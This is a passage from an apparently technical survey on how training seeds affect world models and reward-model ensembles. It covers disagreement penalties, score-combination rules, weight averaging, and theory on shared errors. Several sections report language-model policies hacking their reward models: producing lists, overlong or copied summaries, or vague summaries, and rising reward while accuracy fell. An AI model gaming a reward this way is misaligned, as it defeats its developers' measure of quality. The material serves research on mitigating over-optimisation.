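disagreement(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

and if this exceeds a threshold, it ends the rollout with a large penalty. The policy therefore learns to stay where the networks agree.

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar cut-off on a simulated robot arm. They took policies trained with MBPO and added a planner that used the world model to prepare for changes in the arm's mechanics. The planner improved on the original policy when it used the cut-off, but did worse than the policy alone when it didn't. This planner pushes predicted states towards bad outcomes, which may take the model further from its training data than ordinary planning would.

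Evidence also comes from hardware. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a small one-wheeled robot whose policy was trained on rollouts from an ensemble of networks. The method stops a rollout when the networks disagree too much or when too much uncertainty has accumulated during the rollout. After 11 minutes of real driving data, the policy raced substantially better than a conventional controller.

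### How well disagreement measures error

The penalty and the cut-off both rely on disagreement as a sign of error. Singh (2026) tested this assumption on the Robotic World Model in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, published shortly before the audit. A later version of that model trains policies from recorded data and, like MOPO, subtracts the disagreement between five members from the reward. Before training anything, Singh rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs and gradients exactly matched those of the released code.

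The five members share one large recurrent network, or trunk, that reads the robot's last 32 states, and each adds only a small output head. The trunk accounts for 89% of each member's weights, and the members' predictions can differ only in how their heads use its output.

Disagreement still ranked errors well. Over 100-step rollouts (two seconds of movement), its rank correlation with the error was 0.90. Part of this correlation arises because errors usually grow during a rollout, as does almost any measure of uncertainty. But disagreement predicted error better than a count of steps did at every length from eight steps onwards. When Singh compared forecasts within the same rollout and at similar depths, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.42.

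The spread between members was far too small to reflect the prediction errors. If it were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors, about 68% of errors would be smaller than it, but over 100 steps only 4.6% were. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

Much of this growth comes from how the released code runs a rollout. After each step, it averages the five heads' predictions and gives every head that average as its next input. The spread at step 100 therefore reflects only the differences that arose in the last step. When Singh instead fed each head its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

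Singh then trained new ensembles on the small public dataset, some with a shared trunk and others with fully independent networks, each with its own seed. The table shows coverage for 100-step rollouts in which each member follows its own predictions. The middle column is the squared one-step error divided by the squared error expected from the spread, so a correct spread would give 1.

| Ensemble of five | One-step squared error ÷ predicted | Coverage (68% expected) |
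|---|---|---|
| Released model, shared trunk | 174 | 33% |
| Retrained, shared trunk | 7.6 | 46% |
| Retrained, independent networks | 2.6 | 60% |

Ensembles trained from separate seeds did better, but their networks still differed too little from each other to account for their errors. The table's results for retrained ensembles come from only four independent test rollouts. In a larger test with 20 such rollouts, coverage was 42% for shared trunks and 48% for ensembles of three independent networks. The independent networks also had 3.5 times as many weights in total, so the improvement may not come from the seeds alone.

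Rescaling partly corrects the spread. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each rollout length on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. For the released model, this brought the share of errors within one standard deviation to within ten percentage points of 68% at every length, but large errors remained too common. At 100 steps, 84% of errors were within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a bell curve. Results were mixed for retrained models on episodes they had never seen.

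The study trained no policies, so it is unclear how much these faults matter for one. A larger λ would correct a spread that is too small by a constant factor, but no single λ can correct a factor that grows along the rollout. However, Singh reads MOPO's penalty as a limit on the error of each step, so the growth does not by itself make the penalty fail.

The later audit, for which Singh trained simulators from scratch on physics data, suggests that a λ that suits one world model can be wrong for another. While a good policy walked, the heads of the released model disagreed by 0.46 on average, and those of Singh's simulators disagreed by 1.08 to 2.04. With the same λ, a policy in one of these simulators learned to end each predicted episode after one step, down from 228, because the penalty for continuing outweighed any reward for walking. The simulators differed from the released model in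 data and training as well as seed, so how much the seed contributed is unknown.

### Separating the model's seed from the policy's

As with reward models, chance in policy training can look like a difference between world models. Singh's fine-tuning experiment included two runs that differed only in their seed, with two policies trained in each saved copy. The table gives the policies' walking scores, where 1 is perfect walking and 0.07 is standing still.

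| Fine-tuning steps | Model seed 0, two policies | Model seed 1, two policies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.509 and 0.710 | 0.751 and 0.441 |
| 20 | 0.086 and 0.101 | 0.084 and 0.102 |
| 80 | 0.060 and 0.045 | 0.065 and 0.077 |

After five steps, the two model seeds had almost equal averages, 0.61 and 0.60, but policies trained in the same model differed by 0.20 and 0.31. Comparing only the first policy from each model would have made seed 1 look much better, and comparing only the second would have reversed the result. The extra fine-tuning ruined the policies under both seeds.

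In this small experiment, the policy's seed mattered more than the model's. But both world-model runs started from the same released weights, and models trained from different random weights might vary much more. Policy training can also fail completely, as it did for three of the 40 policies in the whole experiment. In one copy, two policies scored 0.50 and 0.41, and the third scored zero.

Fixing one seed and varying the other is a poor way to estimate how much of the variation comes from each. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tried this with reward functions written by a language model and policies trained on them. Its estimates of the policy seed's share of the total variance ranged from 124% to 440%, though a true share cannot exceed 100%. The study also trained policies for all 25 combinations of five reward functions and five policy seeds, and the same crossed design would work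 for world models.

The world model's effect is harder to separate from the policy's in agents such as Dreamer and TD-MPC, which plan or learn using compressed summaries of what they observe. These agents usually train the world model and the policy together, and the policy collects the data that the world model learns from. A new seed therefore changes the model, the policy and the data at once, and the usual plot of average reward over several seeds combines all three effects. To isolate the world model's effect, researchers would have to freeze each trained model, train several new policies inside it, and test them in the real environment.

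An ensemble inside such an agent does not replace this experiment. Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *InDRiVE*, added several small prediction networks to DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer, in a driving simulator. They rewarded the agent for reaching states where these networks disagreed, which is the opposite of MOPO's penalty, because the aim was to explore:

exploration reward = (1/d) × sum over the d outputs of the variance between networks

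The small networks all take the same compressed state from one world model as input, and training them does not change that model. Their disagreement therefore can't show how a world model trained from a new seed would differ.

### Video world models

Some researchers now test robot policies inside world models that generate video, because trials on real robots are slow. For this use, a world model should rank policies in the right order. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports running eight fixed policies in a standard robot simulator and in two video models. One model ranked all eight in the same order as the simulator. The other swapped several and underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. A developer using the second model to choose a policy could have picked the wrong one.

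The two models differ in far more than their seeds, so the comparison doesn't show how much either one's ranking would change if it were retrained. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) finds similar reversals among five world models. When the models generated video quickly, in only two sampling steps, some ranked two robot policies in the opposite order from real trials. The paper notes that its reported uncertainty for this test covers one trained copy of each model and leaves out variation between training seeds.

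The seeds in this work are usually evaluation seeds. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a test of how well video models predict policy failures, distinguishes seeds for the scene, for the policy's random choices and for the video model's sampling. All three can change while the video model's weights stay the same, so changing them can't show whether a retrained model would rank the policies differently.

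## Combining reward models from different seeds

Fixing the seed is the easiest way to deal with variation between reward models. If the hardware arithmetic is also deterministic, every rerun produces the same reward model, which helps developers find bugs or reproduce published results. But the seed still affects which responses the model overrates. Every rerun overrates the same responses, and every policy trained on the reward model can exploit them.

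It is also hard to pick a good seed in advance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models that differed only in their seed, then ran best-of-n with each. Best-of-n did not over-optimise the model with the highest validation loss, but it did over-optimise others with lower losses. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, ranked their reward models by accuracy on unfamiliar summaries, and in one best-of-n comparison the second-ranked model chose better summaries than the first. The alternative is to train several models and combine them.

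### Rules for combining scores

An ensemble of five reward models gives each response five scores. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need a single number, and researchers have tried four main ways to produce it:

- the mean of the scores
- the median
- the minimum
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement

Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation of the scores as a penalty, while Coste and colleagues subtract the variance multiplied by a constant λ.

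The rules can lead to different choices. In the invented example below, one model scores a bad answer far too high, and one model scores an excellent answer far too low.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Bad | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 6.0 | 1.40 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| Excellent | −1.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 1.36 | 1.9 | −1.0 | 0.18 |

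The mean picks the bad answer because one score of 6.0 outweighs four low ones. The median picks the excellent answer, but it would fail if three of the five models overrated the same response. The minimum and the standard deviation penalty both pick the sound answer. They rule out the bad answer, but one mistaken low score can also make them rule out the excellent one. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 picks the sound answer too. Its strength depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one ensemble may not suit another.

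Every rule except the mean also requires the models to share a zero point. Each model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant. These constants shift every response's mean score by the same amount, but they can change which model supplies the minimum or the median. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore use a training loss that pulls scores towards zero.

### Ensembles of fine-tuning seeds

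Coste and colleagues tested ensembles with the method of Gao and colleagues, using a reward model with seven billion weights instead of human judges to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In a more realistic version, they flipped 25% of the labels, because human judges often disagree at about that rate. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained network, and the seed determined only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training data.

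In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of reward models with 44 million weights each raised final quality over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, quality still eventually declined when the ensemble used the mean score, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of the quality score is arbitrary. Win rates are clearer. With noisy labels, the ensemble's choice beat a single model's choice on about 58% of prompts under each rule. For reward models with 1.3 billion weights, the figure was 72% with the mean and 74% with the variance penalty.

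In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced quality. Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the benefit. With noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy maximised the mean reward, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth model usually added little.

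In the sample answers, the ensembles reduced repetition but not factual errors. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model wrote a long paragraph repeating that the airport was a major hub. Policies trained on ensembles gave shorter answers, but their distances to the same airport ranged from 10.7 to 70 miles. Presumably none of the small reward models could detect a wrong distance, so combining them did not help.

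### Ensembles of pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences to compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of one came from different pretraining seeds, while the members of the other shared a pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Each ensemble scored a response by the mean of its members' rewards. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the response chosen by best-of-n, from 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for replies, beat one from the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model.

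| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million weights | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Replies, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

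Varying the pretraining seed gave a better ensemble than varying only the fine-tuning seed in all six cases. For the largest summary models, varying the pretraining seed cut the share of prompts without a win from 14.7% to 10.0%, or by about a third, while varying only the fine-tuning seed cut it by about a seventh. This fits the earlier rough estimates of a correlation of 0.8 between the errors of models that share a pretraining seed and 0.5 between those of models that don't. By a formula in Afrin and Shihab (2026), *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, averaging five models would leave 84% of the error variance if they shared a pretraining seed and 60% if they didn't.

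For these summary models, the choice of rule mattered less than the choice between pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds. With five pretraining seeds, the win rate was 90.0% for the mean, 89.5% for the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the minimum. Even the minimum did better than any rule with fine-tuning seeds.

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models using PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on these data, as the judge. Both kinds of ensemble again outperformed single models. In best-of-n, the advantage of pretraining-seed ensembles over fine-tuning-seed ensembles was statistically significant for summaries but not for replies.

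Reinforcement learning optimises harder, and ensembles delayed the resulting decline in quality but did not always prevent it. For summary models with 770 million weights, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 let the policy move further from its starting point. The judge's average score then fell from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 with an ensemble of different fine-tuning seeds, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with an ensemble of different pretraining seeds. With the smallest reward models, the score fell in all three cases.

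The main obstacle is the computation required, since a developer has to pretrain five networks and then run all five on every response. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained networks for other researchers to use. A single larger reward model may be an alternative. On summaries, one model with 3 billion weights did as well as five with 770 million each (3.85 billion in total).

### Reward hacks that every member shared

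Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways in which policies had changed drastically during reinforcement learning. They found several that even ensembles of pretraining seeds did not prevent:

- The helpful assistant wrote lists far more often. About 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected responses alike. After training, about half the policy's responses were, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members.
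- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long, and the longest passage they copied from the post also doubled in length. In the preference data, people had favoured longer summaries and copying only slightly.
- Policies trained for factual support wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. A vague summary is easier to support than a precise one. Ensembles brought little benefit on this task.

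None of the four rules can correct an error that all the members make. If five models each overrate lists by two points, the mean, median and minimum are all two points too high, and the standard deviation does not change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves into regions far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

They reached a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues, who found that ensembles with a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation. This may be because the labels in the Coste study came from another neural network. Similar networks may learn such labels more easily than human ones, so the ensemble members would have fewer errors in common.

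### Averaging weights instead of scores

Several methods reduce the computation an ensemble needs by sharing most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one shared network with three separate final layers produced policies about as good as those trained with three separate reward models. The shared version needed one pass through the data, while each separate model had three. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews such methods, ensembles that train small additions throughout the network resist reward hacking better than those that vary only the last layer.

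Ramé and colleagues instead merge several reward models into one. Their method, called WARM (weight averaged reward models), has four steps:

1. Take one pretrained language model, fine-tuned on example responses, and train a new last layer while the rest stays fixed.
2. Make several copies and fine-tune each on the same preferences, with a different data order and slightly different settings, such as the learning rate.
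3. Average each weight across the copies.
4. Use the resulting network as the reward model.

Reward models need to start from the same pretrained model if their weights are to be averaged. The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so averaging two unrelated networks can mix units with different roles and produce a useless network. Copies of one pretrained network usually keep their units in matching roles. Sharing only random starting weights isn't enough, because training from scratch moves the networks too far apart for averaging to work.

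Ramé and colleagues checked this by blending pairs of fine-tuned reward models. On unfamiliar summaries, each blend's accuracy was at least the weighted average of the two models' accuracies. But Kwok and colleagues found high loss barriers between some fine-tuning runs of language models, so a developer would need to repeat the check for each new set of reward models.

The table compares the cost of the methods for ensembles of five.

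| Method | Pretraining runs | Full fine-tuning runs | Full networks run per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining seeds | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Different fine-tuning seeds | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Five last layers on a shared network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Averaged weights | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Weight averaging can also reduce the effect of wrong labels. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, the averaged network fitted fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged scores, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. They explain this with a simplified network in which one layer detects a feature and the next gives it a weight. If a share p of the runs learns the feature, then

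strength after averaging scores = p

strength after averaging weights = p × p = p²

A feature that only one run in ten has learned, perhaps by memorising a wrong label, keeps a tenth of its strength when the models' predictions are averaged and a hundredth when their weights are averaged. A feature that every run has learned keeps its full strength under both methods, even if it is a fault. Ramé and colleagues warn that if all the reward models rely on response length, the averaged one probably will too.

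In their main reinforcement learning experiment, a policy trained on the weight average of six reward models beat a policy trained on the best single one in 79.4% of comparisons. The large language model that had supplied the preference labels also judged these comparisons. Averaging ten models delayed the decline in quality but did not raise peak quality. Because of cost, the researchers tested score averaging with only two models. Averaging the two models' weights worked better than averaging their scores, but the researchers did not compare weight averaging with a full-sized ensemble.

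WARM cannot merge networks from different pretraining runs, which were the most useful source of diversity in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. It also produces only one score per response, so a developer cannot measure or penalise disagreement between the reward models.

### Variance-aware optimisation

Banerjee and colleagues limit how far the policy moves by penalising increases in a response's probability more heavily when the reward models disagree about it.

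The researchers illustrate the idea with a policy that chooses among three options. It starts by choosing each with equal probability, which gives an average true reward of 1.48. The first option has the lowest true reward, but its estimated reward is much noisier than the others, so it sometimes looks best. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy estimates and optimised a policy for each. When they ignored the noise, the optimised policy did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time. When they took the variance of each estimate into account, the figure fell to 0.15%. That is only one or two draws in 1,000, so the exact value is uncertain.

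A developer who trains one reward model with a fixed seed effectively has one sample of the models that different seeds would produce. Rerunning that seed gives the same estimates, so the developer cannot tell from a rerun whether the model is one of the 39% that make the policy worse.

The example favours a cautious method because the noisiest option is also the worst. If that option had been the best, avoiding it could have lowered the true reward.

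For language models, the method changes one term in the usual objective:

ordinary: r − log(new probability / starting probability)

variance-aware: r − σ² × log(new probability / starting probability)

Here r is the mean of the ensemble's scores for a response, and σ² is their variance. If a response's probability doubles, the logarithm is 0.69, so the penalty is 0.69 when the variance is 1 and 2.8 when the variance is 4.

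Banerjee and colleagues state that the best policy under a KL limit weighted in this way is

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r / (βσ²))

so it favours responses with a high ratio of score to variance. As written, this formula depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Suppose one response has a score of 3 and a variance of 4, and another has a score of 2 and a variance of 1. The ratios are 0.75 and 2, which favours the second response. Subtracting 5 from both scores changes the ratios to −0.5 and −3, which favours the first. The exact solution avoids this by subtracting a constant from every score before dividing, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The training objective is not affected, since it never divides by the variance.

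### The experiments with 80 policies

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the ten last layers on a shared network described earlier. They trained 80 policies with the ordinary objective and 80 with the variance-aware one, then scored them with a larger reward model. Of the ordinary policies, 29% did worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. The average scores, 0.31 for the ordinary policies and 0.34 for the variance-aware ones, did not differ significantly, but the variance between policies was lower with the variance-aware objective (0.012, compared with 0.076).

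All 160 policies used the same ten scorers, so the differences between runs came from chance in policy training. In the three-option example, by contrast, the reward estimates vary from one draw to the next. Testing the effect of that variation would require a new ensemble for each policy.

The variance-aware runs probably also had a much stronger penalty overall, since the ten scores had an average variance above 4 on benchmark responses. A stronger penalty on every response might also have reduced the spread by keeping all the policies closer to the starting policy.

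In six further experiments, the uncertainty came from prompted language models instead of seeds. Each model gave a range of plausible scores for a text, the training reward was a random number from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The share of policies that did worse than the starting one fell in all six, by between 5 and 29 percentage points. The errors were unbiased by design, which makes them easier to handle than a real reward model's. The benefit shrank when the researchers narrowed the scoring scale from 1–100 to 1–10, which made the uncertainty more even across responses.

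### When errors are related across responses

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the variance-aware policy is no more likely than the ordinary one to do worse than the starting policy. For this proof, they assume that each score equals the true reward plus a normally distributed error with mean zero, and that the errors on different responses are independent.

A reward model's errors on different responses are unlikely to be independent, because similar responses tend to receive similar errors. Suppose a policy spreads its probability evenly over 100 long answers, and the error on each answer has a standard deviation of one point. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the error in the policy's average score has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. If the reward model overrates or underrates all the answers by the same amount, the standard deviation is 1 point. Even a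 correlation of 0.25 between the errors gives about 0.5 points. Assuming independence would therefore understate the error by a factor of five to ten in these two cases.

In principle, developers could also estimate how errors on different responses are correlated. But with ten reward models, they could find at most nine independent patterns of disagreement, while a policy can write a practically unlimited number of responses. The estimate would also leave out any error that all ten models share.

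### Tests on newer language models

An ensemble is not always the best way to handle uncertainty in a reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a method that needs only one. Reinforcement learning makes a response more or less likely depending on whether its score is above or below the average of the policy's responses to that prompt. The method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse that decision:

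smallest change = |score − average score| / ‖h − average h‖

where h is the list of numbers that the last layer receives for a response. If a score is 0.5 above average and the distance in the denominator is 10, a change of 0.05 in the weights is enough. If the distance is 2, the change has to be 0.25. The method then multiplies each response's effect on training by 1 − ε / (smallest change). With ε at 0.02, the factors are 0.6 and 0.92, so the less reliable score has less influence.

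This single-model method addresses much the same uncertainty as training ten last layers from different seeds, without training any of them. Ono and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, including an ensemble with Coste and colleagues' variance penalty, on summarisation and instruction-following. They used policies and reward models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, and a larger reward model as the judge. The single-model method had the highest win rate in most settings. Like the ten last layers, it does not account for errors in the layers beneath.

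Combining models from different developers should give more diversity than changing the seed, but it does not always prevent over-optimisation either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on school mathematics problems without the correct answers. Four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, evaluated each solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they assigned to the word "Yes". The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, which may have contributed to the rise, but the other three had fixed weights.

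## What agreement between seeds does not show

Independently trained networks usually share their training data and architecture, and often their pretrained weights, and any of these can lead all of them to the same mistake. Agreement between them therefore does not show that an answer is reliable, only that it is unlikely to be the result of chance in a single training run.

### When disagreement matches the error rate

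Inferring accuracy from agreement works well on ordinary image tests. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their seed. The error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so a developer could roughly estimate a classifier's accuracy on new images without labelling them.

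As in Jordan's argument about test-set variance, the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. But calibration has to hold for unanimous answers too, so an image that every run labels "cat" must be a cat. Assuming calibration therefore rules out any mistake that all the runs share, and a developer needs labels to check whether the ensemble is calibrated.

Calibration can fail on unfamiliar data. Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers on one style of picture and tested them on others. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. The gap between disagreement and error was larger for McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models. None scored above 4% on passive sentences, so each was wrong on at least 96% of them, while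 any two disagreed on at most 8%.

### Shared and individual error

Write the error of network j on some input as

error_j = c + u_j

where c is the part that all the networks share and u_j is the part peculiar to network j. Suppose these parts are independent and average zero. Afrin and Shihab show what happens when a developer averages J such networks:

error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

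expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the networks' scores and their mean. It depends only on the networks' individual errors, because an error shared by all of them shifts every score and the mean by the same amount. Averaging the scores shrinks the individual errors but not the shared error.

Take five networks whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The shared and individual parts then each have a variance of 0.5, and the average has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. Five independent networks would have brought it down to 0.2. The number of independent networks that would do as well as J correlated ones is

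effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

which is 5/3 in this case. However many networks the developer adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, or 2.

A developer who assumed the networks' errors were independent would be badly overconfident. Applying the usual formula for the standard error of an average to the spread between the five networks gives √(0.5/5) = 0.32, but the true standard deviation of the average's error is √0.6 = 0.77. With 100 networks, the calculated figure would fall to 0.07, while the true one would fall only to 0.71.

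Low disagreement can even go with high error. The table compares two invented ensembles of five.

| Ensemble | Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The networks in B disagree ten times as much, yet their average is much more accurate.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

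No statistical analysis of the scores can get round this problem. Afrin and Shihab's proof, from August 2026, is short. Leave aside any constant offset for the prompt, so that each network's score is the response's true quality q plus an error. Now take any function h of the response that averages zero over the responses:

score_j = q + error_j = (q + h) + (error_j − h)

Reward models trained from different seeds can give the same scores whether they are all accurate or all share the same error. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are lists and half are prose, and five reward models all score the lists two points higher. The lists may really be two points better, or they may be no better and every model may overrate lists by one point and underrate prose by one point. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles failed to prevent a similar reward hack. The scores are identical in both cases, and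 so are any averages, rankings or measures of disagreement computed from them. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or an extra assumption about the errors.

Outside evidence is also noisy. If a developer measures quality with independent noise of variance τ², the same noise enters every network's measured error and looks like a shared error. In the five-network example, a noise variance of 0.4 would raise the apparent error variance of the average from 0.6 to 1.0.

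Afrin and Shihab propose adding a second outside measure whose noise is independent of the first's. The developer calculates the ensemble's errors against each measure, then takes the covariance of the two sets of errors instead of the variance of one. The noise averages out, leaving 0.6. In a simulation, the method's estimates were within 0.002 of the true value, 0.625, at every noise level.

Suitable pairs of measures are hard to find. In one comparison, the scores of two learned judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge must be a poor measure of quality on open-ended prompts. Running programs against tests would be more objective, but the small language model that wrote the programs solved none of the tasks.

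Mathematics answers are easy to check exactly, so the researchers used them to try to calculate a guaranteed limit on the harm from shared errors. With 80 problems, the limit was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of responses. Averaging five reward models worked slightly better on these problems than using one, but the average picked a correct answer on only 10% of the 120 test problems, although the 32 candidates included a correct one on about 37%.

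They also measured the errors of four reward models from three families, using a reward model from a fourth family as the standard of quality. The effective number was about 1.5. The true number is uncertain, because noise in the standard makes this figure too low and any error the standard shares with the four models makes it too high.

### Agreement when knowledge is missing

Networks can also agree because each has learned the best available prediction, even though important knowledge is missing. Young proves this for networks trained on many small tasks, each requiring a prediction from a few examples.

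In a version of Young's example, every task has a hidden switch that is on or off with equal probability. The examples in the task are coin flips unrelated to the switch, and the network has to predict a label that matches the switch 90% of the time. The best prediction from these examples is 50%, so every well-trained network predicts 50% whatever its seed, and disagreement is zero. But anyone who knew the position of the switch could predict the label with 90% accuracy. That knowledge would remove 0.368 of the 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the label (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), so those 0.368 nats are epistemic.

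Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. The networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 nats near the start of training to 0.00035 nats at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The networks can represent the best possible prediction, and no other prediction has an equally low loss.
- With enough training, the network from every seed approaches that prediction.
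- The measure of disagreement is bounded, changes continuously with the predictions, and is zero when all members agree.

Disagreement then falls to zero for an ensemble of any size, and the missing knowledge is still missing.

The networks' prediction of 50% is correct given what they know, and a developer who looks at it can see that the label is uncertain. But the agreement between the networks does not show that the uncertainty is pure chance or that nothing more can be learned. More coin flips would never help, but a few labels from the same task, of the kind the networks have to predict, would soon reveal the switch.

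### Disagreement that depends on the starting weights

Young's other theorem covers the opposite case, where many solutions fit the data perfectly. It applies to the earlier linear model, with more weights than training examples, noise-free labels, very small training steps and Gaussian starting weights of standard deviation α. In this setting, trained models disagree only because training does not remove all the randomness in their starting weights.

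To compare this with the right amount of uncertainty, suppose the true weights also came from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, but with standard deviation τ. This is the prior, a statement of what is plausible before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give a posterior, which describes what is plausible afterwards. The variance of the posterior prediction has the same form as the ensemble's variance, with τ in place of α, so

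ensemble variance / correct variance = (α/τ)²

If τ is 1, the ensemble's variance is 100 times too small when the developer starts training with α = 0.1, and 100 times too large with α = 10. Developers normally choose α to make training stable, not to match τ.

The ratio is the same for every input, so in this model disagreement still ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty. This assumes that the prior is equally wide in every direction. If the true weights vary more in some directions than in others, the ranking can also be wrong.

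Neither theorem describes a typical deep ensemble exactly. Young expects practical ensembles to fall between the two cases, because their training stops after a limited time and they may not fit the data perfectly.

### Making an ensemble Bayesian

An ensemble can represent missing knowledge correctly if its developer designs it to. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a linear model with a Gaussian prior of variance λ and Gaussian label noise of variance σ². For each member, the developer draws a set of weights w₀ from the prior, adds fresh noise to the training labels, and then chooses the weights w that minimise

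Σ (noisy label − prediction)² + (σ²/λ) ‖w − w₀‖²

Each trained member is then an exact random draw from the posterior.

A model with a single weight shows how this works. Let λ and σ² both be 1, and let y be one noisy measurement of the weight. Bayes' rule gives a posterior with mean y/2 and variance ½. The procedure minimises

(y + noise − w)² + (w − w₀)²

and the minimum is halfway between y + noise and w₀. Its mean is y/2 and its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = ½, as required. Ordinary training would end at w = y from every seed, with no disagreement at all.

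Deep networks have no such guarantee, but Osband and colleagues propose a similar recipe. Each ensemble member is the sum of two networks, one that training adjusts and one that keeps its random weights. Training makes the sum fit the data, so the members agree on the data. Elsewhere, the fixed networks tend to keep their predictions different. The developer still has to choose the scale of the fixed networks, but can base that choice on what is plausible and choose the starting weights separately to keep training stable.

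Very wide networks need this kind of addition too. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) prove that, in the infinite-width limit with a squared loss, adding a suitable fixed random function to each ensemble member makes it a draw from a Bayesian posterior. The members of an ordinary ensemble are not draws from any Bayesian posterior, because their random starting functions lack the variance that corresponds to the weights below the last layer. The added function supplies this variance.

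The difference matters for an agent that has never received a reward. The members of an ordinary ensemble may all agree in predicting zero reward everywhere. In one of Osband and colleagues' tests, the agent had to make up to 60 correct moves in a row, each with a small penalty, before it received any reward. Of the ensembles they compared, only the one with fixed random networks succeeded on the longer versions. The test measures how well an agent explores, but it doesn't check whether the size of the disagreement is right.

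Even an exact posterior can be wrong if the assumptions behind it are wrong. If every ensemble member is a straight line and the true function is a curve, the members will converge on the same wrong line as data is added.

### Model size and shared training

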